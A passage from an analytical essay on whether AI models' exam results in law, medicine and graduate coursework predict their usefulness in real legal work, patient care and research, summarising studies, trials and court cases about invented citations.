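Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, two of the original researchers, told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile and thought it conservative, because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and compared it with candidates from before the pandemic, which may have set back later students. Neither reason resolves Martínez's objection. Harsh essay marking might mean GPT-4 deserved more than 297, but it doesn't change how many people score below 297. The Illinois July chart also dates from before the pandemic. The 90th percentile was about right for February candidates in Illinois but misleading for bar candidates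 in general.

In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Martínez also checked the score itself. GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, almost the same as the original 75.7%, but its accuracy depended on the prompt. It got 70.9% right (64th percentile among first-time test-takers) when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% (87th percentile) when given solved examples and a detailed prompt.

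The written score is less reliable. The graders compared GPT-4's answers with good sample answers from Maryland instead of using the official marking guide. They reported no training as bar examiners, and at first they knew they were marking a model's work. A written score nine points lower would put GPT-4 at the 24th percentile of first-time candidates instead of the 42nd. It would still have passed comfortably, because its total was 28 points above the usual pass mark. But it probably did worse than the average first-time candidate on the written half, which is closer to a lawyer's daily work.

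### Written exams in Poland and Thailand

Later models have also done worse on written legal exams than on multiple choice. Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts, tests would-be members with 50 multiple-choice questions and then gives them two hours to write a judgment. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model on this exam. The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, but the official committee failed every model on the written judgment. The models' errors included citing the wrong legal provisions and arguing illogically.

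In Thailand, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) mixed essays by eight models with essays by 42 law students for *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*. The examiners had written the three questions specially and did not know that any models were taking part. The models, which ranged from leading commercial systems to freely available ones, averaged 13.12 out of 30, below the usual pass mark of 15 but well within the students' range.

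Marking is part of the difficulty. All three Thai examiners marked the same 15 answers. On one question, some answers reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Whether a model passes a written exam may therefore depend on who marks it, which is much less of a problem with multiple choice.

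### Exam scores and Chinese court cases

*LEGALSCOPE* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on both exam questions and material from real court cases. Some of the 28 are the same model at different settings. The exam part has 861 questions, 603 of them from the United States and the rest from China, the United Kingdom and Australia. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 graded each answer against a reference answer.

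For the case part, Han and colleagues took 56 Chinese judgments, removed the names and split them into 138 disputed issues. They summarized the facts of each issue and wrote two prompts for it, one asking the model to argue for the court's decision and the other against it, for a total of 276 prompts. The models had to choose the relevant law from memory and were not allowed to add facts. Each answer received three marks, each from 0 to 4, for how relevant the cited law was, how well the answer kept to the facts and instructions, and how sound its argument was.

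One prompt asked for a defence of a court's refusal to order a second expert assessment in a medical malpractice case. An answer by the model Qwen3 235B cited suitable rules, but it also said the first assessors had reviewed emergency records and electrocardiograms, which the case summary had not mentioned. A lawyer who did this in court would be inventing evidence. The answer got 4 for its law, 1 for keeping to the facts and 3 for its argument, or (4 + 1 + 3)/3 × 25 = 67 out of 100.

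The models averaged 72.6 on the exam questions and 73.0 on the cases. These similar averages don't show that the two were equally hard, because Han and colleagues revised the marking scheme for the cases twice to bring it closer to a lawyer's marks. An earlier, stricter version gave an average of 58.0 for the cases.

The correlation between models' exam and case scores is more informative. It was 0.817, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.93. The American questions predicted the Chinese case scores (0.820) at least as well as the Chinese questions did (0.788), although American law doesn't apply in Chinese courts. There were only 94 Chinese questions, so their results are noisier, but the similarity suggests that much of the correlation reflects general ability rather than knowledge of particular laws.

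Legal questions may still add some predictive value beyond a general academic test. For 14 of the models, Han and colleagues also had scores on a general Chinese academic test, which correlated with case scores at 0.808. Without the weakest model, that correlation fell to −0.52, while the correlation for the Chinese legal questions was still 0.62. This is only weak evidence because it comes from 13 models.

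### Range restriction among the strongest models

The weakest of the 28 models, LLaMA 3.1 8B, is a small model from 2024 that scored 45.6 on the exam and 31.6 on the cases. No law firm choosing a model in 2026 would consider it, yet it contributes a lot to the correlation of 0.817. Han and colleagues did not report the figures below, which are new calculations from the paper's table of scores.

| Models included | Number of models | Correlation between exam and case scores |
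|---|---|---|
| All | 28 | 0.82 |
| All except LLaMA 3.1 8B | 27 | 0.72 |
| Exam score below 75 | 17 | 0.93 |
| Exam score above 75 | 11 | 0.18 |
| Exam score above 75, except GPT-5.5 High | 10 | −0.14 |

Range restriction explains part of the fall from 0.82 to 0.18. The standard deviation of exam scores is 9.5 points among all 28 models but only 4.6 among the top 11. If the relationship between exam and case scores were the same at the top, with the same amount of scatter around it, the correlation there should be

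r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation among all the models and u is the ratio of the two standard deviations. With r = 0.82 and u = 0.48, this gives about 0.56.

The rest of the fall may be due to chance. With only 11 models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.47 to 0.70, which includes 0.56. Exam scores may also actually become less informative among strong models. Either way, they are a poor basis for choosing between two strong models. Gemini 3 Flash beat GPT-5.5 Medium on the exam, 84.6 to 79.7, but lost on the cases, 73.6 to 91.0. Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 had identical exam scores, but Grok 4.5 scored 10 points higher on the cases.

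The case scores depend on who does the marking. Two practising lawyers marked all 28 models' answers to ten of the prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. Across these 280 answers, their marks had a correlation of 0.312 with the automatic ones, compared with 0.910 on exam answers. When the case marks were averaged for each model, the correlation rose to 0.703, but the two lawyers' averages agreed more closely with each other (0.841).

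Some of the disagreements between GPT-5.5 and the lawyers correspond to which company made the model being marked. GPT-5.5 gave GPT-5.4 Mini, also from OpenAI, an average of 91.7 where the lawyers gave 76.7, and gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash 70.8 where the lawyers gave 82.5. Han and colleagues hid the models' names from GPT-5.5 but could not rule out that it was biased toward its own family's style. In another new calculation, replacing the automatic marks with the lawyers' raises the correlation between exam and case scores among the top 11 models from 0.18 to about 0.44. The higher figure is based on ten prompts, so it is no more reliable than the lower one, and the true correlation for strong models is unknown.

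The "real cases" in these prompts are also simplified. Each one neatly summarizes a single issue, whereas a lawyer starts with a file of documents that may contradict one another. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this sort of work. They tested models working alone, and no client's case depended on the answers.

### Models compared with professors and junior lawyers

For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), sixteen professors from 14 US law schools met in 2025 to compare models' legal explanations with their colleagues'. They wrote 40 questions of the kind contracts students ask in office hours, along with short answers. Two Google systems answered the same questions: Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, which could consult the course textbook. The professors then read answers in pairs, without knowing who had written them, and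 chose the one they would rather give a student.

In 2,918 comparisons, the models beat the professors about 75% of the time. The professors flagged 3.5% of the models' answers and 12.1% of their colleagues' answers as harmful to a student's learning. Gemini won almost as often on hypothetical cases (74%) as on questions about what a case or statute says (77%), so its advantage was not limited to recall. Longer answers tended to win, but length and other stylistic features did not fully explain the models' success.

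The professors' individual win rates against the models ranged from 3% to 51%, and the share of their answers flagged as harmful ranged from 1% to 40%. In a ranking based on all the comparisons, Gemini came first, the best professor second and NotebookLM third, so the models were about as good as the best professor and far better than several of the others.

This study also tested models working alone, and it measured what professors prefer, not what students learn. Julian Nyarko, who led it, said in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that the team was "not advocating for wholesale adoption of AI tutors". Still, the study is good evidence that models can now write well about legal questions with no single right answer, an ability the multiple-choice half of the bar exam cannot test.

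Contract review is closer to paid legal work. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024) compared models with junior lawyers and outsourced reviewers, using senior lawyers' conclusions as the correct answers. The best models identified legal issues at least as accurately as the human reviewers, took seconds instead of hours, and cost 99.97% less. The researchers work for Onit, a legal technology company with an interest in such results. The models again worked alone.

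### Trials of people using AI

Lawyers are more likely to work with a model than to hand their work over to it, so trials of people using AI are more relevant to most practices. The first such trial used GPT-4, the model that had passed the bar exam. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with or without GPT-4, then graded the work without knowing who had used it. The 60 students each drafted a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a client memo, according to Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*.

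GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. If it wrote as well as a lawyer in the top tenth, as its bar result might suggest, the quality should have improved more, because the students were free to use what it wrote. Martínez's percentile for the written half of the bar exam would have been a better predictor of the small improvement.

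Later models helped more. *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports a trial of OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before answering, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources first. The trial had 127 students, according to BABL AI's *Study Shows Legal AI Tools Can Improve Work Quality, Speed*. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the students' work, and productivity rose by 34% to 140% in five of the six tasks. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that hallucinations (false statements or invented sources presented as real) were about as common with Vincent AI as without AI, but that o1-preview introduced new ones.

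In a 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota, about 100 students summarized legal sources, applied them to a client's problem and revised a memo. AI raised overall performance by nearly 60% without harming the students' own reasoning, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. However, the blog Midwest Frontier AI points out that the comparison group also used AI for final edits. The trial therefore compared early and late use of AI more than it compared AI with no AI.

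Models' exam scores and their usefulness to students have both risen since 2023, as we would expect if exams track a general ability. But the tasks and participants changed between trials, so the trials don't measure how much more useful a model with a higher exam score is. They also used students and invented clients. An experienced lawyer might gain less from the same tool, or might be better at noticing its mistakes.

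### Invented citations in court

Evidence about real clients comes mostly from things going wrong. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list kept by Charlotin, covers court decisions about material that AI invented, usually citations of cases that don't exist. With some exceptions, it includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material. The list had 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, of which 1,492 were from the United States, according to the legal AI company Vaquill AI. It grew by about five decisions a day between those dates.

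Many of these decisions involve people who represented themselves, but licensed lawyers make the same mistake. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

Clients can lose their cases as a result. In December 2025, a court in Oregon permanently dismissed the claims in a case after a lawyer's briefs cited invented material. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over an appeal against a murder conviction that included police testimony made up by ChatGPT, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Lawyers can also lose the right to practice. In November 2026, Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had been dishonest about citing four invented cases and had committed other violations, according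 to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

The count could rise even if models weren't getting worse, because more lawyers use AI each year, and judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for invented citations. Nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write, so the list can't give an error rate. It also can't show how often AI helps a client, because courts have no reason to mention a brief whose citations are all real.

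UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found that tools designed to look up real legal sources still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. These rates are old and current tools may do better, but even with a much lower rate, a lawyer would have to check every citation before filing.

The bar exam was unlikely to reveal this weakness, because its multiple-choice questions don't require citations and its practical tasks supply the legal materials. Passing the exam also doesn't guarantee that a person will check sources, since nearly all the lawyers in these cases had passed it.

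### Which legal tasks the exam foretold

The bar exam was an early sign of what models would do well when someone else has already gathered the facts. They can explain legal rules, apply them to a short scenario, find issues in a contract and help draft a memo from a packet of sources. On most of these tasks, the good results came from models newer than GPT-4, so GPT-4's pass predicted what later models could do better than it predicted what GPT-4 itself could do for a lawyer.

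Bar exam scores did not predict how models would handle sources and evidence. Models still sometimes invent cases, and in LegalScope some added facts to the record. These errors matter more in practice, where a client can lose a case over an invented detail that might have lost a few marks in an exam.

These studies provide no evidence about much of what lawyers do, such as negotiating a settlement, questioning a witness or advising a frightened client. One reason may be that, according to *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024), legal tasks are easiest to evaluate when correct answers are easy to identify and the evaluator has the relevant information. Researchers have mostly studied tasks of this kind, which are also the most like an exam, so exam scores probably appear to predict performance better than they would if studies covered all of a lawyer's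 work. Clients' outcomes are even harder to study because law has no equivalent of a hospital's death rate.

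## From medical licensing exams to patient care

The best models now answer nearly every question correctly on medical licensing exams such as Germany's. Researchers have also studied whether models know enough medicine to handle a real case, whether people who consult them make better decisions, and whether patients end up healthier. A good result on one of these questions has been a poor predictor of the result on the next, although people read a high exam score as answering all three.

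### Questions that doctors ask

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. They tested three general-purpose models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) against two AI tools built for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the three tests. The first two used MedQA, the set of licensing exam questions, and HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of simulated consultations, with three AI models assessing the answers. The third used 100 questions based on real queries from doctors. Three doctors marked each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had written it.

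The general-purpose models beat the specialised tools on all three tests, from exam questions to doctors' own queries. The test using doctors' queries matters most because the other two, MedQA and HealthBench, are public and may be in the models' training data. Oermann's team added it after peer reviewers raised this problem. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer of the first version thought the benchmark result might be broadly right but saw "fundamental flaws" in the design.

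The makers of the specialised tools objected. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, because they had asked for access to its system for an AI tool of their own. Oermann stands by the results and says the team made the required disclosures. UpToDate complained that outsiders can't repeat the third test, because the researchers published only a sample of its questions. In a later preprint, OpenEvidence's tool did better than the general models, but the company helped to collect the data and paid the doctors who marked the answers.

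Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who took no part in the study, told Spichak that the doctors' marking would favour general models because those models write more fluently. That could explain some of their lead. The study also compares written answers to questions a doctor had already formulated, so it doesn't show whether doctors who use the higher-ranked systems treat patients better.

### Clinical records

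Clinical notes are much messier than exam questions. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks built from 59 collections of health records, case reports, online consultations and other clinical text in nine languages. The tasks included predicting a disease, finding the symptoms mentioned in a note and assigning billing codes. DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 92 on a set of USMLE questions, scored 44.2 out of 100 on BRIDGE. The best score was 44.8, or 55.5 when models were first given five solved examples of each task.

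Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) took the 44.8 to mean that the strongest model handled fewer than half of the tasks. In fact the score is an average of different measures, and the best results varied enormously by type of task:

| Type of task | Best score, without solved examples |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether one statement follows from another | 87.6 |
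| Sorting texts into categories, such as diagnoses | 70.9 |
| Finding medical terms in a note | 49.4 |
| Judging how similar two texts are | 48.5 |
| Summarizing | 34.7 |
| Extracting events and their details | 31.8 |
| Answering patients' questions in free text | 18.4 |
| Assigning standard medical codes | 9.9 |

Models did well where they had to choose from a short list, as in a multiple-choice exam. The low scores for free text are harder to interpret, since a good summary may differ greatly from the reference summary. Medical codes do have right answers, and models scored only about 15% on them even when given solved examples. But no people took these tests, and a doctor assigning codes from memory might also do badly. A fall from 92 to 44 therefore doesn't mean that a model is half as capable in the clinic as on the exam.

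BRIDGE is more useful for comparing models. Several models given further training on medical material did worse than the general models they started from. One small Llama model scored 29.0, and its medical version scored 20.2. Wu and colleagues suspect that some medical models were trained too heavily on sets of medical questions. If so, the extra training on exam-style questions made them worse at reading records.

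### Diagnosing real cases

Low scores on BRIDGE contrast with AI models' strong results in diagnosis experiments. In April 2026, *Science* published a study from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center that tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. According to the magazine Reason, the model's list of possible diagnoses for a set of published case studies included the right one 78% of the time, compared with about 30% for doctors. On five cases about what to do next, the model averaged 89% and doctors 34%.

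The researchers also tested the model on cases from an emergency department. At triage, when staff know least about a patient, the model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases. Two experienced doctors did so in 55.3% and 50%. Two other doctors judged the answers without knowing their source.

These results are compatible with BRIDGE, because it mostly tests clerical skills that diagnosis doesn't need. Wu and colleagues also found that models did best on tasks about diagnosis and prognosis. On the first question, the studies together show fairly clearly that a good model, given a written account of a case, has the knowledge to suggest a diagnosis at least as well as many doctors. In all of these studies, however, someone else had already decided what information to write down.

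### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people without medical training can use the medical knowledge in a large language model. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, without seeing those answers, listed the conditions each scenario might involve.

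The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used chatbots, one based on GPT-4o, one on Llama 3 and one on Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant read up to two scenarios as if the symptoms were their own, chose a level of care and named the conditions they thought relevant. An answer counted as right if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list. Each group gave 600 responses.

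The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants with a chatbot did far worse than the chatbot alone. Each of the three chatbot groups named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of answers. The control group, which had no chatbot, did better at 47%, according to The Decoder. Participants with a chatbot chose the right level of care at most 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

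### Where the conversations failed

Averaged over the three models in the table, a relevant condition appeared in 95% of the models' own answers, 69% of conversations and about 34% of participants' final answers. Roughly 26 percentage points of the drop came from conversations in which no relevant condition came up, and another 35 from participants who left out a condition that had appeared in the model's replies.

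The first loss was partly due to people giving the models incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed for the diagnosis, and the participant supplied more later in only seven of those. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but didn't say where they were or how often they came. The model suggested indigestion, but the correct diagnosis was gallstones.

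The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave someone in the UK an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The second loss occurred because participants had difficulty choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34% of which were on the doctors' list. Participants then named an average of 1.33 conditions, 39% of which were on the list. This was only slightly better than if they had chosen at random from the models' suggestions. A doctor could have discarded most of the wrong suggestions, but people with that ability have less need of a chatbot.

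### Tests that did not predict the failure

Bean and colleagues tested whether exam scores could have predicted how well participants did with each model's help. They picked 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score on a condition with how well participants using that model did on the matching scenario. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the participants using it got the scenario right.

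In this comparison, one condition had only six matching exam questions and another had ten, so chance alone could hide a moderate correlation. The results also differ mostly between conditions rather than between models, and with only three models, the study can't show whether a higher-scoring model would help people more. It does show that a passing score on a topic doesn't guarantee that people will get good help with it.

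Developers often test chatbots on simulated patients, which are cheaper than people. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participant, instructed to use plain language and act as if it had no medical knowledge. These simulated participants named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real ones. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either every time or never. Real people were only slightly more likely to choose the wrong level of care in scenarios where the simulated participants often did, and no more likely to miss the relevant conditions in scenarios where the simulated participants often missed them.

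Both kinds of test skip the work of interviewing a patient. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis the doctor made from only the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final one. An exam question provides such an account in a few well-chosen sentences, so a high score doesn't show that a model could get one from a patient.

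### Newer models

The participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024, and the paper appeared in February 2026. Unlike today's leading models, none of the three models reasoned at length before answering. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would score higher on medical benchmarks but doubt that people using them would necessarily do better. Members of the team write in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of triage with newer systems suggest the same problems remain.

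The best-known of those studies gives only partial support. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) examined a service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 short cases, varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms, and collected 960 responses. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

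That figure comes from just two medical situations, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and 28 of the 33 errors involved the asthma attack. In an additional test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke, the service made no such errors in 128 responses. Combining the two tests gives an error rate of 17%. The researchers also made the service choose one of four options, whereas in ordinary use it could ask questions or tell the patient what to watch for.

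Still, an exam score would not lead anyone to expect failures of this kind. In the asthma case, the model identified an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, then explained it away. In the case of a patient who reported suicidal thoughts, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 versions that gave only symptoms. When the researchers added normal blood test results, which don't make the patient any safer, the banner appeared in none of the 16.

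Other tests suggest that newer models have improved more in medical knowledge than in judging how urgently a patient needs care. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compared 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases and found no overall improvement from older models to newer ones. The best, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 gave the best answers of three models to patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three treated some urgent cases as less serious than they were.

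None of these tests involved people using the models, so they can't show whether the gap between a model and its users has closed. A trial sponsored by Huazhong University of Science and Technology could help show this. It enrolled 6,360 people in China and, according to its listing on Veeva, compared those using DeepSeek with those using a search engine. It finished in July 2025, but its results do not appear to be public.

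The most promising evidence comes from a chatbot that leads the conversation. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 US adults on the Google Health app. Some used an ordinary chatbot to prepare for a doctor's appointment, and others used one of two versions that led them through set steps. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to the patient's health, and about as safe. People who had these conversations were more likely to feel prepared and know what to ask. But feeling prepared doesn't mean they made better decisions, and the trial did not measure anyone's health.

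Some doctors think chatbots should be compared with the help people can actually get. Robert Wachter of UC San Francisco argues in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that a chatbot's advice is much better than nothing and better than a relative's. He may well be right, but the control group in the UK study had a search engine, as most people with a chatbot do, and did at least as well as the chatbot users. Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School discourages people from using chatbots in an emergency, but recommends them before or after an appointment, when a doctor can correct any mistakes.

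### Doctors who use AI

Early trials found that AI systems gave doctors little benefit, even though a doctor should be better than a member of the public at describing a case and judging the answer. Bean and colleagues cite one trial in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In another, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI system than without it, and the system again did better alone. Doctors evidently rejected some correct suggestions, or accepted some wrong ones, because they couldn't tell which were right.

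Those trials used written cases or stored images. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested a language model on patients who had come to a clinic for treatment. Their 2025 trial took place at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by the company Penda Health. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, provide most of the care there. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of these officers to work with or without a tool called AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients.

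AI Consult used GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during the visit. It showed a green light if all seemed well, yellow for a possible problem and red for a serious one. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, one of the officers, describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert with advice to check his heart because it was beating fast. Njeri heard a murmur and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

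The tool improved the officers' diagnoses and treatment plans. A panel of doctors reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult, while the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The model cost four cents per patient, less than the 15 cents saved on antibiotics.

An earlier release of GPT-4o was also one of the three models in the UK study, where it did not help people at all. The difference must be largely due to who was using it and how. The officers did not have to know what to ask, because the software checked their notes and alerted them when something looked wrong. They were also trained to examine the patient and act on an alert.

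Even so, the officers often did not fully follow good advice. The panel looked at 1,000 red alerts and judged the model's advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. The officers followed it fully in 20%, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. In 72% of cases, the panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified.

### Whether patients got better

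Better notes did not lead to a clear improvement in patients' health. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included deaths and unresolved symptoms. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. For example, one clinic accounted for 23% of patients in the AI group and 9% in the control group.

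A trial of this size could only have detected a large effect. The smallest difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

d = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the usual rate of failure and n is the number of patients in each group. With p = 0.02 and n = 4,650, d is about 0.008. The tool would have had to cut failures from 2.0% to about 1.2%, a reduction of 40%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference. By the same formula, that would be enough to detect a reduction of about 10%.

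A trial like this would also be too small to detect the benefit of having a doctor with a higher exam score. Among hospital patients in Pennsylvania, USMLE scores one standard deviation higher were associated with about 6% lower odds of death. Detecting a 6% reduction in treatment failures at Penda's clinics would require more than 400,000 patients. The Kenyan result is therefore weak evidence against AI Consult. It rules out a dramatic benefit, at least over two weeks in well-run clinics, but AI Consult could still help patients as much as having a doctor with a much higher exam score.

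There is even less evidence on systems that treat patients with little supervision. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) notes that developers now report "autonomous" systems for primary and emergency care, and argues that these systems are not yet safe even though they don't lack medical knowledge. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested a diagnostic chatbot in a primary care clinic, but a feasibility study tests whether a system can be used there, not whether patients fare better. No randomised trial seems to have shown how patients fare when an AI system prescribes for them without a doctor checking the prescription.

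### Breast screening without a credential

The strongest evidence that AI can improve care comes from a mammogram-reading system that could not take a medical exam. In Sweden, Gommers and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists using AI or, as usual, by two radiologists without it. They reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. In the interim results, AI had cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to the medical news site ecancer.

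Finding a cancer earlier doesn't always help the patient, so the trial also counted cancers found between screenings, which tend to be more dangerous. These were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. It will take longer follow-up to learn whether fewer women die of breast cancer.

Several things made this job easier than advising a patient. The system received a standard image, so its performance didn't depend on how well a woman could describe her symptoms. It did one task, and a radiologist who knew that task well used the result. The trial of 106,000 women also included enough cancers for researchers to see a difference. The chest X-ray study shows that a capable system and a trained radiologist are not always enough, so hospitals could not have assumed this result. They learned it by randomly assigning women to the two kinds of screening and counting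 the cancers, which is much slower and more expensive than giving an AI system an exam.

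## From graduate coursework to research

It took a very large trial to show that AI helps radiologists find more breast cancers, whereas computers checked a proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics in about a day. Mathematics is also where the most striking achievements have followed mediocre exam results. In January 2023, ChatGPT barely passed graduate finals, and by the end of 2026 its successors and rivals had helped to settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. No other example better supports treating a passed exam as an early sign of greater achievements.

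### Finals in business, law and engineering

In *Would Chat GPT3 Get a Wharton MBA?*, Wharton business school professor Christian Terwiesch (2023) gave ChatGPT questions from the final exam of a core MBA course in operations management and graded it a B to B−. One question asked for the bottleneck in an iron refinery. ChatGPT correctly picked a reactor that holds 200 tons for four hours, and so handles only 50 tons an hour, and its explanation earned an A+. On a similar question about a cranberry plant, it again named the right machine but calculated that five unloading docks could handle 300 barrels an hour, when the answer was about 2,800 (5 × 60/8 × 75). Terwiesch gave this answer a C at best, though it would have received full marks from anyone grading only the final answer.

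Terwiesch concluded that ChatGPT could automate some of the skills of analysts, managers and consultants. The paper's recommendations are mostly for business schools, which he says should set rules for AI in exams and teach students to work with it.

In the same month, *ChatGPT Goes to Law School* (Choi, Hickman and colleagues, 2023) reported ChatGPT's results on four final exams at the University of Minnesota. Professors graded its exams blind, mixed in with those of real students, except in taxation, where every question was multiple choice.

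| Course | Grade | Rank in class |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional law | B | 36th of 40 |
| Employee benefits | B− | 18th of 19 |
| Taxation | C− | 66th of 67 |
| Torts | C− | 75th of 75 |

This averages to a C+, enough to graduate but low enough to put a student on academic probation. ChatGPT stated legal rules well and wrote clearly, but it often missed what a question was about. In one constitutional law essay, it clearly identified only one of five issues. It correctly answered 8 of 29 tax questions involving math, no better than guessing. Choi and colleagues saw "considerable promise and peril" for legal education and practice.

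Engineering came next. Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, collected 5,579 questions from 50 courses at EPFL, a Swiss technical university. They put each question to GPT-4 in eight ways and took its most common answer, which was right 65.8% of the time. GPT-4 would have passed every physics bachelor's course they tested if the pass mark were 50%, and a third of them if it were 70%. Borges and colleagues saw this as a threat to universities, because students could now pass without learning, and urged universities to redesign their assessments. The study left out projects, the part of a degree most like research.

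Mathematics was a weak point in all three studies. Terwiesch noticed mistakes in arithmetic suitable for 11-year-olds, and GPT-4 did worse in EPFL courses that required mathematical derivations than in those that required text or code. Someone using these results in 2024 to guess where AI would first make major discoveries would probably have ranked mathematics near the bottom.

### Exams written to be hard for models

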